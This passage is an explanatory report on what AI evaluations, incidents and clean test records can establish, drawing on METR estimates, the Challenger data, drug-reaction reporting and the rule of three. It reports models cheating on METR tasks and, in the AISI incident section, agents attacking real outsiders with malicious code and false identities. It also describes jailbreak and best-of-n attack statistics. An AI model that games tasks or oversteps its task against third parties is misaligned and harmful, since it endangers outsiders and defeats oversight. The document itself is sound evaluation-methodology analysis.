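The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model did exactly the same things in all three calculations.

METR calls counting cheating as failure its standard method, and an earlier report supports this. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it rescored clear cases of cheating as failures, which gave an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. Counting them as successes would have given 3 hours 50 minutes. So METR didn't invent the rule to get a convenient figure for Sol. But the rule changed the earlier estimate by a factor of only 1.4, and METR could reasonably say then that it made no difference to the conclusions. With Sol, the same rule was one of the main factors that determined the result.

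The 11.3-hour figure is the right one for a rough comparison with earlier models that METR scored the same way. Sol may be capable of more, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

The 71-hour estimate is the hardest of the three to use. METR discarded the attempts with cheating, which left it with no data for several of its informative long tasks. If Sol is more likely to cheat when it can't solve a task, the remaining attempts will make it look more capable than it is. The estimate's interval also extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

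The 270-hour figure is not a reliable measure of ability either, because it lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. It does show how much the estimate depends on how cheating is treated. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

The refund company could face the same problem. Suppose its agent pays a customer the right amount but skips a required approval. The customer would call this a success, but an auditor would call it a failure. How the company counts such cases hardly matters if they happen once a year, but if they happen every day, its failure rate depends mostly on that decision. People who see the two possible rates before deciding will find it harder to decide fairly.

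METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows how checking for mistakes can bias a result. Staff reviewed many failed attempts by an earlier version of the model and found seven faulty tasks. Removing these raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it examined only failures, so it could not find faulty tasks that let a model pass too easily. Removing the same tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon by a similar proportion, about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

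### Two results from one biology trial

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without language models on a series of tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Those without them could use the internet. The planned endpoint was whether participants completed the core series of tasks.

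The completion rate was 5.2% among people with language models and 6.6% among those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined results from the individual tasks. It estimated that people with language models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

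The planned result is good evidence that these models, used in this way, didn't enable most beginners to complete the work, but it is poor evidence that they made no difference. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation from those numbers gives a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of completion rates, so the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction. The result also provides little evidence about newer models or people with scientific training.

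The figure of 1.4 uses more of the data, because people who failed to complete the series could still succeed at some of its tasks. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and its interval includes both no effect and a moderate disadvantage, so it does not establish that language models make beginners 40% more successful. It also does not apply to completing the whole series, which is closer to what people worry about.

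The result can still inform a cautious decision. Taken at face value, the interval implies roughly an 85% chance of some benefit, which a government may want to consider when deciding whether to pay for another trial. Researchers could register success on individual tasks as the new trial's main outcome and use the 1.4 to estimate how many participants it needs.

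## What can an incident or a failure found by chance establish?

One confirmed double payment shows that the refund agent can pay a customer twice, whether or not the company had an evaluation plan. This finding doesn't depend on the choice of scorer or question format, which can change a failure rate by many points.

A clean result is much weaker evidence about what a system can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that seeing an AI system do something sets a lower bound on its abilities, whereas failing to see it sets no upper bound. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in a benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. The 5% result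 was accurate for the first testers' set-up but far below what the model could do. No later test could show that the model had been unable to do what the second team saw it do.

This argument is about the most that a system can do. A clean result can still be evidence about how often it fails.

### Is the failure genuine?

One case is enough to support an existence claim, but the claim then depends on getting that case right. Suppose the agent has handled 50,000 refunds, and one customer in 10,000 misreads a bank statement and complains about a double payment that never occurred. The company would receive about five such complaints even if the agent never paid anyone twice, so it has to check the payment record before believing any of them.

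Even if the record confirms that the customer received the money twice, the agent may not be the cause. A clerk could have issued the second refund after the customer phoned, or the bank could have processed a single request twice. The company can probably determine the cause from its logs. Cause is harder to establish in medicine, because a patient who has a heart attack after taking a new drug might have had one anyway.

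The company also has to establish whether the failure happened under the conditions its claim covers. Perhaps an engineer had switched off the check for duplicate payments during a test. The incident then shows that the agent can pay twice without the check, but not whether it can do so with the check on. Pointing this out is a legitimate defence, but almost every failure happens under conditions that are unusual in some way, so a company could defend almost any claim like this. The defence is more convincing if engineers reproduce the double payment with the check off and then fail to reproduce it with the check on.

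### Why one report doesn't give a rate

Even a genuine failure provides very little evidence of how often an agent fails. An agent that fails in one of every 50 tasks will fail about 20 times in 1,000 tasks, and one that fails in one of every 50,000 will fail about 20 times in a million. If customers report one failure in 20, the company should expect about one report in either case.

The number of tasks isn't enough to establish the failure rate, because customers may not report every failure. A single report from 10,000 tasks suggests a rate of one in 10,000 if customers report every failure, but one in 100 if they report only 1% of failures. Even if they reported every failure, chance would leave a 95% interval for the rate of about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

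Some failures are also more likely to be discovered than others. A customer who gets no refund will probably complain the same week, while one who gets two has little reason to mention it. The complaints could therefore make it look as if the agent underpays more often than it overpays, even if the reverse is true.

Verified reports give the company a minimum failure rate. If it confirms serious failures in 200 of 10,000 tasks, then the rate for those tasks is at least 2%, however many more failures went unreported. That would be enough to reject a claim that the rate is below 1%. But a small number of reports can't support that claim unless the company knows how many failures go unreported.

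### Reports of drug side effects

Medicine has the same problem on a much larger scale. According to Trust the Evidence's *The System for Reporting Adverse Drug Reactions should come with a Warning*, Britain created its Yellow Card Scheme in 1964 as an early warning system. Doctors and others use it to report reactions they suspect a drug caused.

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. The median was still 85% in the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

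Regulators cannot reliably correct for underreporting by multiplying the number of reports, because estimates of the underreporting rate vary too much. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 reactions. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which would mean anywhere from about six reactions per report to 50. Regulators also cannot assume that doctors report the worst cases. Among general-practice studies that allowed the comparison, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in several hospital studies it was 95% even for serious reactions.

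The number of reports also depends on who is reporting and on the reporting rules. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates an earlier review that found under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting. The Yellow Card Scheme asks for reports of every suspected reaction to a new drug, but only of serious reactions to an established one, so a new drug can receive more reports than an established drug that is just as safe.

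These systems are still good for detecting possible problems, as they were meant to. If patients on a new drug develop an unusual reaction that goes away when they stop taking it and returns when they start again, a few careful reports can make a strong case that the drug can cause it. Analysts can also compare the contents of reports. Suppose liver damage appears in 10% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about others. A general reluctance to report wouldn't produce that difference, but a newspaper story that made doctors look for liver damage in patients on that drug could. Regulators therefore need a study that follows a known number of patients to find out how common the reaction is.

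### The flights missing from the Challenger data

Nobody knows how many drug reactions go unreported. NASA and its contractor, by contrast, had nearly complete data before the space shuttle Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, but ignored most of it.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints. The forecast for the launch was 31°F. The night before, engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, discussed for three hours by teleconference whether the cold would affect the O-rings. They decided to launch. A seal in the right booster leaked hot gas, the shuttle broke apart, and everyone on board died.

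Nobody had planned the earlier shuttle flights as a test of temperature, but the O-rings were inspected after 23 of them. Montana State University's *Challenger Shuttle O-Ring Data* reproduces the inspection record that the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published in 1989. The record covers the six main O-rings in the joints between sections.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
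|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 8 |
| 72–81°F | 1 | 8 |

The seven flights with damage had temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest had three damaged rings, the warmest had two, and the others had one each. On a graph of these flights alone, the points form a rough U, with no sign that cold is worse than warmth.

Including the 16 flights without damage shows a link between temperature and damage. All four launches at 63°F or below damaged at least one O-ring, compared with only three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about one in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from looking at the data. But Thiokol had told NASA a year earlier, after the flight at 53°F, that low temperature made it more likely that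 gas would get past the seals, so temperature was not an afterthought like Peirce's arithmetic with the poets' ages.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley explain, in the introduction that Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, that people had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contributed no information about temperature. Accounts differ on what the participants saw. Dalal and his colleagues say that the plot of damaged flights played an important part in the discussion. Stanford University's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, a set of teaching notes, says that two Thiokol employees drew up the corresponding table later to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts used that night were even less informative.

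Some participants still argued for waiting until the temperature rose above 53°F, because the coldest flight so far had damaged the most rings. The engineer Roger Boisjoly insisted that temperature mattered. In the end, Thiokol recommended launching and told NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive".

Using data from all the flights, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. These estimates deserve some caution because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch. Such estimates can also be sensitive to a single flight. In the Stanford notes, a simpler curve fitted without one unusual flight gives a 96% chance of damage to any given O-ring at 31°F, while including that flight lowers the chance to about 82%. Even without a precise estimate, people could see that the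 only four launches below 65°F had all caused damage and that this launch would be much colder.

### Survival as proof of safety

NASA officials also mistook the success of earlier flights with eroded O-rings for evidence that erosion was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman describes this error in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, and compares it to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

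In one case the hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman replies that if an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode either. Since nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights than on others, nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

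NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. The 24 flights before the Challenger accident had all returned safely, but this is weak evidence for the managers' estimate. A shuttle with a one in 100 chance of failure would survive 24 flights about 79% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the managers is only 1.3. The O-ring erosion that NASA had been seeing since the second flight was more informative. Feynman points out that a vehicle as safe as the managers believed would produce a string of perfect flights, whereas a more dangerous one would have troubles and near failures, such as this erosion.

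One finding contradicted NASA's analysis. Engineers had calculated that erosion in another type of joint, in the booster's nozzle, could never exceed 0.090 inches. After a flight in April 1985 they found a ring with 0.171 inches of erosion, which was enough to refute the limit. NASA's project manager replied that the limit applied only to rings that had sealed, and that this one had never sealed because an earlier leak test had missed the problem. He may have been right about that ring. But the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Presidential Commission, suggested that the analysis's failure for the nozzle joint should also have cast doubt on it for the type of joint that later destroyed Challenger.

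NASA also changed its definition of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. According to Feynman, shuttle officials came to count only a complete fracture, and under that definition no engine had failed.

### Ten runs out of 122

A recent AI incident is better documented than most because investigators reviewed every run, including those where nothing had gone wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes the incident in its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, AISI staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. On July 28, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving the test system. AISI stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed all of them, using software and human experts.

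In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

The ten runs establish that AI agents can act against outsiders without being told to, at least under this test's settings. Before July, a developer could have called that risk mostly theoretical. The runs don't show how often agents do this in other settings, and 8% would be a poor estimate of that rate.

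The 8% figure averages over models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI had happened to run Mythos 5 less often, the overall figure would have been lower even with no change in any model's behavior.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a failure in one run made failures in others more likely. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so dividing 19 by 122 runs would be even more misleading than dividing ten by 122.

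AISI had also deliberately made the test permissive by giving the agents access to the open internet and switching off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve without exceeding the task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the information they needed. Few of these conditions apply when a company uses an AI agent to process refunds. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating the counts as a failure rate for commercial products.

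In August, AISI also couldn't say whether the agents had understood that their targets were real. An agent that attacks a target it believes is simulated is still dangerous, but the attack doesn't show that it would knowingly attack a real person. AISI later gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions and let it continue. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the model attacked just as often. It frequently justified this by concluding, wrongly, that the target was simulated. The follow-up makes missing information a less likely explanation for the attacks, but it doesn't fully settle what the model believed.

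Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes replays that Anthropic ran itself. Starting from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The 83% applies only to an agent that has reached that point. If one task in 1,000 led to a similar situation, and Mythos 5 behaved the same way there, it would attack in about one task in 1,200.

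### What a plan would have missed

AISI carried out its 122 runs to compare two versions of a cybersecurity test. A perfect comparison would have shown how well the models solved the challenge. AISI learned that the models were targeting strangers only because someone was watching the network for other reasons.

Every plan has this weakness because people can only write down failures they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it is likely to get worse as AI systems become more capable, because systems trained very differently from humans may find ways to cause harm that no human tester would consider. The refund company could score 10,000 randomly drawn transcripts for double payments without noticing that the agent sometimes reads one customer's bank details to another. An engineer who opens a few transcripts out of curiosity might notice it.

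A discovery can also justify action before anyone knows how often the failure occurs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Waiting for a reliable estimate would have been foolish, since getting one in the same way would have exposed more strangers to the agents.

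The runs that lead to a discovery are a bad sample for estimating how common the problem is. Suppose a failure occurs in one run out of 200, and laboratories test agents in batches of 100 runs. About 61% of batches will contain no failures, and nobody will investigate them. Among the investigated batches, the average failure rate will be about 1.3%, more than twice the true rate of 0.5%. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should help because it didn't find those evaluations through the July alarm.

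Peirce advised anyone who notices a property in a sample to draw another sample, and AISI has done something close to that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI ran several models in a simulation with their cyber filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack of the same general type in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI could count how often each model produced this type of failure because it was now looking for it. These are not deployment rates, and AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently.

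AISI says information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing models in this way, but that spotting failures not seen in previous models remains an "urgent and open technical question". Someone looking for new failures should follow up anything strange and change the test as they go, but someone measuring a known failure has to keep the test the same and count every run, including runs in which the failure doesn't appear.

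Shared records of incidents could help with the first job. In October 2026, three American government agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent significantly exceeds its task or evades oversight without anyone instructing it to. Eurasia Review argues that organisations should also record near misses, in a common format that covers the agent's assignment, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Such a system would probably have the same problems as the Yellow Card Scheme. A laboratory that monitors its agents closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't, so it may look more dangerous. To make the reports comparable, each laboratory would also have to say how many runs it had done, under what conditions, and how carefully it had checked the ones that raised no alarm.

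## What does a clean record of spot checks and ad hoc tests show?

Apart from the one customer's report, all the evidence in the refund company's file is favorable. Engineers noted no serious failures in 400 transcripts, and an afternoon of improvised attacks found nothing. The company would like to use this evidence to show that its agent fails seriously in fewer than one task in 100. Whether the evidence supports that claim depends on several assumptions, and the calculation is simplest when all of them are true.

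### The rule of three

Suppose an engineer drew 400 tasks at random, each task succeeded or failed independently of the others, and she never missed a serious failure. If the agent fails each task with probability p, it gets through n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks on average would produce 400 clean transcripts with probability 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. In this ideal case, the clean record would be strong evidence for the company's claim.

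The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. The rate p that would leave only a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. For 400 transcripts, the limit is about 0.75%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. But the upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. A limit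 of 12% corresponds to about 25 patients. The small series had too few operations to show much about such a rare injury, so their higher limits don't necessarily mean that their surgeons were worse.

### From a limit to a probability

The 95% in the rule of three is how often the method gives a limit above the true rate. It isn't the probability that this agent's failure rate is below 0.75%. The company would need a prior for the failure rate to calculate that probability.

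Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people with clean records should state such a prior openly. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, a contrast agent (a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan) causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Radiologists try a new agent on 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, 12 times the risk of the old one.

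Winkler and his colleagues instead start from a prior whose average is the old agent's risk, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After 167 clean patients, the average falls to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

That is a lot of reassurance from 167 patients, since an agent as risky as the old one would have harmed none of them about 78% of the time. The two starting judgements sound reasonable, but the curve Winkler and his colleagues fitted to them also implies a roughly two in three chance that the new agent harms fewer than one patient in a million. Few radiologists would believe that of a new agent when the old one harmed 15 patients in 10,000.

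Even priors meant to be neutral can give very different answers. Winkler and colleagues compare several that statisticians use to assume as little as possible. After ten clean cases, these give 95% limits ranging from almost zero to about 24%. When there are no failures to count, the prior has a large effect on the answer, however carefully it was chosen.

Using the upper limit to be cautious can also go wrong. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for certain rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at about one in 4,300, which gave Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The paper's best estimate of the rate, one in 14,000, gave her a 5.3% chance. The cautious figure therefore made a serious disease look less likely. The refund company could make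 the same mistake with a program that flags double payments. If it assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with its records, it will more easily dismiss real alarms.

### Failures that readers miss

The company's engineers read transcripts when they had time, so they probably missed some failures. Suppose they notice only 30% of the serious ones. If an agent fails once in 100 tasks, they would then notice a failure in only 0.3% of transcripts, and the agent's chance of a clean record would be 0.997⁴⁰⁰, or about 30%. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.75% to 2.5%, which is too high to support the company's claim. The company would need 998 clean transcripts, instead of 299, to bring the agent's chance of passing below 5%.

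An average detection rate can also hide types of failure that the checks never detect. A transcript may end with "Your refund is on its way" whether the bank paid once or twice. If the engineers don't check the payment record, they may catch every insult but miss every double payment. Their clean record can then bound the rate of insults, but not the rate of double payments, however many transcripts they read.

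### Which transcripts people read

The engineers' choice of transcripts can strengthen or weaken a clean result. Suppose they read the ones that looked odd, and serious failures are three times as common in those as in all tasks. An agent that fails on 1% of all tasks would then fail in 3% of the transcripts they read. If the engineers noticed every failure, the agent's chance of a clean record would be about one in 200,000, so a clean result would be much stronger evidence than one from the same number of transcripts drawn at random.

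Suppose instead that they opened easy cases, in which failures are a fifth as common. The same agent would then have a 45% chance of a clean record, or 79% if they also noticed only 30% of failures. If every failure was in a long transcript and they opened only short ones, a clean record would be certain.

The company doesn't know which of these happened, so for an agent with a 1% failure rate, the chance of a clean record could be anything from almost zero to 100%. The company could guess how likely each way of choosing was and average them, as the auditor did with the five transcripts whose selection she didn't know, but the result would depend mostly on the guess. Even an engineer who remembers looking for odd cases may have been wrong about what a failure looks like, since an agent that confidently pays the wrong person can leave an ordinary transcript.

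Transcripts that resemble each other also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If the engineers read 25 refunds from one afternoon, all for the same cancelled concert, the agent probably handled them similarly. Kaur discusses this problem for test prompts written from templates. A common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the company's 400 transcripts count as about 118, and the chance of a clean record at a 1% failure rate rises from 1.8% to 31%.

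Kaur warns that this is only a rough approximation for counts of failures and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between groups. For these numbers, that model gives about a 14% chance of a clean record. The correction is smaller, but the chance is still well above 5%.

A change of model can cause a bigger loss of evidence. If the company switched to a new language model after the engineers had read half the transcripts, only 200 of them come from the current agent. Even if the sample has no other problems, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of producing 200 clean transcripts.

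### How rare a failure can a clean test rule out?

Kaur also calculates when testing for rare failures becomes impractical. The paper is a preprint by a single author, so other researchers may not have checked it, but its mathematics is simple enough that readers can redo most of it.

Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours a lower failure rate over a higher one. If the higher rate is p and the lower is p/2, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower after n clean cases is ((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ. With perfect detection, 400 clean, independent transcripts favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 7.5 to one. If the engineers notice only 30% of failures, the ratio in favour of the lower rate falls to 1.8 to one.

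The number of clean cases needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. The table gives Kaur's figures.

| What the clean result should achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour half the rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Favour half the rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Favour half the rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

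The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 100 to one. At a failure rate of one in 100, that takes 915 clean cases, a manageable number. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, far too few for failures that happen once in 10,000 cases.

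Kaur then supposes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent cases. If the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result can't favour half that rate over the full rate by two to one. Below that point, Kaur wants developers to stop enlarging the benchmark and look for another kind of evidence. The exact boundary isn't very meaningful, because 100,000 is an assumed budget and the two-to-one standard is a choice. A company with millions of logged tasks could apply the same standard to lower failure rates, as long as it could detect failures in all of those tasks.

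The paper also claims that a clean result is sometimes stronger evidence than a single failure, but this depends on which failure rates are being compared. With 520 prompts, a clean result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to one. One failure also favours the lower rate, by about seven to one, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would usually fail about five times. A single failure counts against the agent only when the rates being compared are lower. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to one, while a clean result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to one.

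All these calculations assume the test cases resemble those that will arise in use. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. A clean result on one kind of prompt does not limit how often the system might fail on another kind, unless there is some reason to think the failure rates are related. The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, since most of the real messages came from people with no harmful purpose.

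The refund company's spot checks have an advantage over many planned tests because the transcripts came from real customers. But ordinary customers rarely try to trick the agent, so the transcripts provide little evidence of what would happen if a thief tried to.

### An afternoon of attacks

The company's only evidence about thieves comes from the afternoon of improvised attacks. Kaur would count the whole afternoon as one trial, because the tester adapted each attack to the agent's previous reply. A single trial can be strong evidence if the tester would probably break an unsafe agent and probably fail to break a safe one.

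Suppose a tester who spends an afternoon trying to break an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding if it is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is safe enough. Her chance of finding nothing is then 10% if the agent is unsafe and 90% if it is safe enough, so a clean result is nine times as likely with a safe enough agent. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean cases to provide equally strong evidence for a failure rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000.

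A tester who breaks safe and unsafe agents equally often provides no evidence. If she has a 90% chance of success against both, an afternoon without success is equally unlikely with either, so it doesn't help show which kind she faced. An unskilled tester provides little evidence. If she has a 10% chance of breaking an unsafe agent and a 1% chance of breaking a safe one, a clean afternoon favours "safe enough" by only 1.1 to one. A method's value therefore depends on the difference between its success rates against unsafe and safe systems, and a high success rate alone isn't enough. Kaur chose the figures for the stronger testers as illustrations, and nobody has measured these rates for the refund company's tester.

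To measure them, the company would need a positive control, which is a system already known to have the flaw. For example, it could ask the tester to attack an old version of the agent that can pay twice. If she finds nothing there either, her failure to find the flaw in the new version is very weak evidence that it is absent. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the related suggestion that people who test a model's defences could always include a version without them for comparison.

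CSET also describes how people can take a company's promise to "red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to publish the assumptions that would justify such an assurance and let outside experts review them. Developers would have to explain why they think they have considered every important way the system could cause harm. They would also have to show that a system that fails the test tasks couldn't cause the harm by another route, and that the testers brought out everything the system can do.

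Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend these assumptions when the danger is a human misusing the system, because testers can try to match what such a person knows and can remove the system's safety training. They see no way yet to defend them when an AI system causes harm on its own, since it may notice methods that humans don't. The refund company mostly fears human thieves, so its task may be easier, but its tester would still need roughly the knowledge of a competent thief. If a system can recognise tests, every clean result is weaker evidence, whether or not the test was planned, because the system may behave differently when nobody is testing it.

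### Attack success rates

Companies often report the percentage of improvised attacks that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that many comparisons between these percentages are unsound because the percentages measure different things, so a fall from one version to the next may not show progress.

In one published comparison, researchers reported that their new jailbreak (a method for getting a model to do what it would normally refuse) succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for an older method. But they generated 392 responses per request with the new method and scored the most promising one, while they generated only one with the older method. If each response has a one in 100 chance of being harmful, 392 independent responses will include at least one harmful response about 98% of the time, so most of the new method's advantage could have come from the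 extra attempts.

To test repetition without any jailbreak, researchers in the same paper sent plain harmful requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with a setting that makes the answers more random. They got at least one successful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study reported 88% for its most effective jailbreak on that model. The two studies used different scorers, so the five-point difference means little, but a jailbreak that hardly beats asking 50 times may not add much.

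Test prompts can also fail to break the rules they are meant to break. One study included ten prompts that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. The researchers who reviewed them found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers most of these prompts may be working as intended, so a high "attack success rate" on them is poor evidence that it is unsafe.

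Scorers can make two equally safe models look different. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each model, and an automatic scorer is right about 80% of the responses from each. If most of its errors label harmless responses as harmful for one model and harmful responses as harmless for the other, the reported success rates could be 60% and 46%. In practice, researchers who tested Claude 2.1 noticed that their scorers often misjudged one of its safe responses as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

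The refund company could easily make this kind of mistake. If each attack has a one in ten chance of success per try, a tester who tries every attack three times before an update will succeed with about 27% of them, while one who tries each attack once after the update will succeed with about 10%. If the company's notes don't record the number of tries, it may think the update made the agent almost three times as safe when nothing has changed.

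### Proven in use

Engineers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it is "proven in use", meaning it has run for years without a dangerous failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, allows this argument but requires documentary evidence, including evidence that the earlier use was similar enough to the new one.

Applying the rule of three requires good records. The calculation uses a count of hours or tasks, so someone must have recorded how much the system ran. The result applies to one design under one set of conditions, so they must also have recorded which version was running and what it was doing. The calculation also uses a count of failures, so there must be good reason to think that somebody would have noticed and recorded a dangerous one.

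Even a perfect record is too short to support very demanding claims. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that complex software met the strictest safety requirements. They recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they were prompted by the requirement that some systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for one machine.

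They looked at testing, models of how software becomes more reliable as people fix it, models of how a system's parts fail together, and arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these would support stronger claims than any of them alone, but not claims of such extreme reliability. They concluded that nobody could then validate that level of reliability in complex software.

Someone with no idea how reliable a system is might consider every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. On that assumption, after n clean tasks, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to one half for any large n. After 400 clean refunds, all perfectly checked, a company with no other information should therefore think it about as likely as not that at least one of the next 400 will go seriously wrong. That may be too pessimistic, because few people think a working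 agent is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 1%, but a more optimistic forecast needs a reason from outside the record.

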